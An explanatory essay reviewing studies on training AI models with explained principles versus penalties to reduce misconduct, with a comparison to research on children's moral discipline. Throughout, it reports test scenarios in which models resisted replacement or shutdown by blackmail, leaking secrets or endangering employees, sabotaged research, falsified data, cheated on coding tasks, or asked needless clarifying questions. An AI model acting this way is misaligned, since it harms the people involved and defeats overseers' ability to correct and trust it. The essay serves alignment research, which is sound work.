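The work began with a 2025 report from Anthropic that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. Kutasov and colleagues used this test and two others, in which the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

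Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some part of the training had accidentally encouraged the misconduct. They concluded that the problem was mainly a gap in the safety training, and that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. Further RL also made the misconduct rarer, which would be surprising if RL had caused it.

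The first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good conduct in scenarios much like the tests. The table shows the average rate of misconduct on the three tests after this and other kinds of training, with approximate amounts of data.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Model declines the harmful option | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Model declines and discusses its ethics and values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
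| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 3 million tokens | 19% |

The model declined the harmful option in every transcript in the first set of about 10,000, yet copying them removed only about a third of the misconduct. The researchers also selected transcripts with their RLHF reward model, which worked even worse. They think the reward model, like Claude, judged conduct poorly in these situations. Its low scores would therefore have been unreliable as penalties too.

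To get better examples, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and to argue openly against unjust rules. They removed these instructions before training, so the model had to learn to answer this way without them. In one transcript, the model could alter performance data to avoid losing an unfair comparison. It wrote that this would falsify records and chose to object to the comparison through proper channels. In the earlier examples, the model had also declined the harmful option but often gave little explanation.

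The advice examples were much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. An automated response once cut power to 47,000 customers. The model declines to pick a number, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests.

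Most of this effect depended on having another copy of Claude rewrite the model's draft advice to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a long document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewrite, misconduct was 19%, barely below the original 22%. This is strong evidence that the quality of the answers matters, but weaker evidence about the effect of reasons alone, because a rewrite can improve the recommendation as well as the explanation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

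A low rate of misbehavior on the tests could also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near-copies of the tests and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, in situations far from that training. In a broader automated assessment of the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best overall. Its training resembled the tests less, so its good score on them was better evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

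### Principles in documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the principles before the conduct. They trained models on invented articles, podcasts and other documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behaved well. The stories described the characters' reasoning as well as their actions, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. None targeted blackmail, but a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (These models had been through only a little general chat training, so the starting rate isn't comparable with the 22% in the table.)

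Models can learn to recite a document without acting on it. Models that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than the words. But they gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and even Claude Opus 4.5 did this.

The researchers then tested whether the benefit lasted through RL. They trained one version of a smaller Claude model only on ordinary examples. Three other versions also trained on the constitution documents, and two of those trained on extra examples of good answers as well. All four then received RL on tasks that targeted harmlessness. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage, but the version trained only on ordinary examples also improved. So rewards and penalties helped on their own, and the principles added to their effect.

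Another experiment suggests that the effects of penalties can carry over further even without added reasons. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to RL tasks in which users made harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the three tests improved faster than with the plain chats. The original failure may therefore have come partly from the narrow range of settings in the safety training.

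Most of the experiments trained models to copy examples, so they compare demonstrations with and without good reasons but don't compare explaining a harmful act with penalising it. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but they give no figures. Anthropic also ran all the experiments on its own models. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

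### The same examples with different reasons

A study from the Anthropic Fellows Program comes closer to isolating the effect of giving reasons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small Llama model on different documents about an assistant's taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American culture. Both copies then trained on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The chats fitted both values, just as a "no" in the flowerbed fits several rules, and the documents determined which value each copy learned.

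According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the training documents had to state that the value caused the preference, not just mention the two together.

Li and colleagues then used the method to try to reduce misconduct. They trained models on documents that explained why an AI should accept being replaced, partly using Buddhist ideas about impermanence, and how fear of termination can distort judgement. The models then trained on short conversations that showed the intended conduct. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovered that it might be replaced. It could try to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The table shows how often it misbehaved.

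| Model | Original | Examples with written reasoning | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the number of examples needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. But Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents when it had enough examples that included reasoning. Explaining the principles may therefore matter most when examples are scarce, as they usually are for rare and serious harms.

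The researchers also compared three versions of the same five rules. One stated the rules alone, one explained the values behind them, and one added many detailed subrules. The explanations and the subrules both reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. For example, a model might argue that its own deletion is an irreversible action that the rules require it to prevent. Qwen2.5-32B reasoned this way 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. A model given only a list of prohibitions has to guess what each one is for, and if it guesses wrong, it can end up using the rule to justify harm.

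The study covered one kind of misconduct and didn't test whether the lesson survives RL. In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a reader worried that a model with a sense of its own identity might treat such documents as describing a role to play. One of the researchers replied that models are normally trained on the documents before they have such an identity, but that the models in the misconduct tests already had one. The low rates in the table could therefore be partly due to role-playing.

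### Is it the reason that helps?

Adding a reason to training data adds words, which may have an effect regardless of what they say. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, using a habit unrelated to ethics. They trained a small model on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it other kinds of question. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training solution also began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. When they replaced that sentence with a neutral one saying that the question belonged to a larger set, the model still boxed 62.5%, which they cannot explain. Other neutral sentences helped less, and none matched the statement of the rule, but a large part of an apparent benefit from reasons could come from something other than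 the reasons themselves.

The same researchers found that reasons can strengthen bad lessons too. A small model trained on answers with explicit reasons for caring about animals showed more concern for them in new situations. Another, trained on reasons to preserve its own operation, argued more strongly against being shut down. Training on reasons seems to extend whatever behavior the reasons support, so someone still has to check that the reasons are good.

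Other groups have had mixed results from training on documents. In *Constitutional Midtraining*, Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained 120-billion-parameter models on documents based on Anthropic's constitution. The rate of blackmail fell by about 18 percentage points, and the difference remained after further training on chat and mathematics. Adding passages of explicit reasoning to the documents had no lasting effect, although the researchers warn that these passages may have been too vague. The models also lost their advantage in conversations that put them under pressure or set one value against another. Those cases resemble the counterweight test, where a reason would be most useful.

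OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a more negative result. The researchers trained one model on stories and articles about AIs that chose well, and another on similar texts about AIs that chose badly. Both sets of texts explained why the AI rejected the alternative. After RL on mathematics and coding, the two models behaved much the same in most chat tests, and neither differed reliably from an ordinary model in tests with tools. Anthropic found that the benefit survives RL, but its RL targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's included no safety training, and the two studies used different documents. The effect of teaching reasons may last only if later training continues to reward the behavior they support.

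A model can accept a reason in conversation and still learn something else from its rewards. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) wanted to stop cheating on coding tasks from spreading to other misconduct. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents explaining that such cheating was acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after RL had taught it to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for other misconduct across runs, while models that had learned to cheat without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculation prompting during RL did prevent the spread.

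Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association, such as between cheese and affordability, more easily than they can override one from pretraining. If so, it would be easier to teach a model why an action is harmful when the explanation fits its pretraining than when it contradicts it. A model's ability to repeat the owner's reason is therefore poor evidence that the reason will guide what it learns next.

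The closest comparison with disapproval is in Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on answers that showed good traits, and its behaviour improved in tests unlike the training conversations. They then tried a method that also trains the model away from a worse answer to each prompt. The results were only sometimes slightly better, and the training was harder to keep stable. An earlier attempt with ordinary DPO had mostly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely without making the good ones more likely. The worse answers merely lacked the desired trait, so the experiment provides little evidence about penalties for serious harm.

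A model can also overgeneralise from good examples. When Google DeepMind trained the model on conversations in which it sensibly asked for clarification, it began to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?". None of these studies compared how two copies of a model behaved in new cases after one was penalised for a harmful act and the other was given an explanation of the harm.

### Explaining harm to children

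From the 1960s, the psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished induction, in which a parent points out how the child's act affected someone else, from power assertion, which includes threats, force and the loss of privileges. He argued that "you hurt him, and he's crying" draws the child's attention to the victim and engages empathy, while harsh punishment draws attention to what will happen to the child. He thought explanation still needed some pressure, because a child first has to stop and listen. In his 1970 review of earlier studies, children tended to have stronger moral standards of their own when their mothers explained more, and weaker ones when their mothers relied on power assertion.

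Elizabeth Gershoff's 2002 meta-analysis of 88 studies covered only physical punishment, the most forceful kind of power assertion. Physical punishment was associated with much higher immediate obedience, by 1.13 standard deviations, although this figure came from a handful of studies with inconsistent results. It was also associated with weaker moral standards, by 0.33 standard deviations. This is a modest gap: if we picked one child from each group at random, the child with less physical punishment would have the stronger standards about 59% of the time. This pattern resembles an agent that passes the stopping test but does worse on the others.

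The cause is uncertain because most of these studies only observed families. Children who misbehave more may provoke more punishment, and parents who explain may also be warmer, less stressed or better off. Parents and children also share genes. Experimenters can't randomly assign children to years of harsh or gentle discipline, but they can train two copies of a model that differ only in the explanations they receive.

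Reasons also work differently in children and machines. In Hoffman's account, the explanation helps because the child already minds when someone cries. Training a language model on an explanation makes it more likely to write similar explanations and act consistently with them, and the experiment with neutral sentences suggests that even irrelevant text can change how far a habit spreads. Children usually hear the reason just after doing the harm, while the Claude models mostly copied good answers to dilemmas. These models had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. A robot without that background would learn nothing from "you're crushing the tulips" until its designers had connected those words with something it could see.
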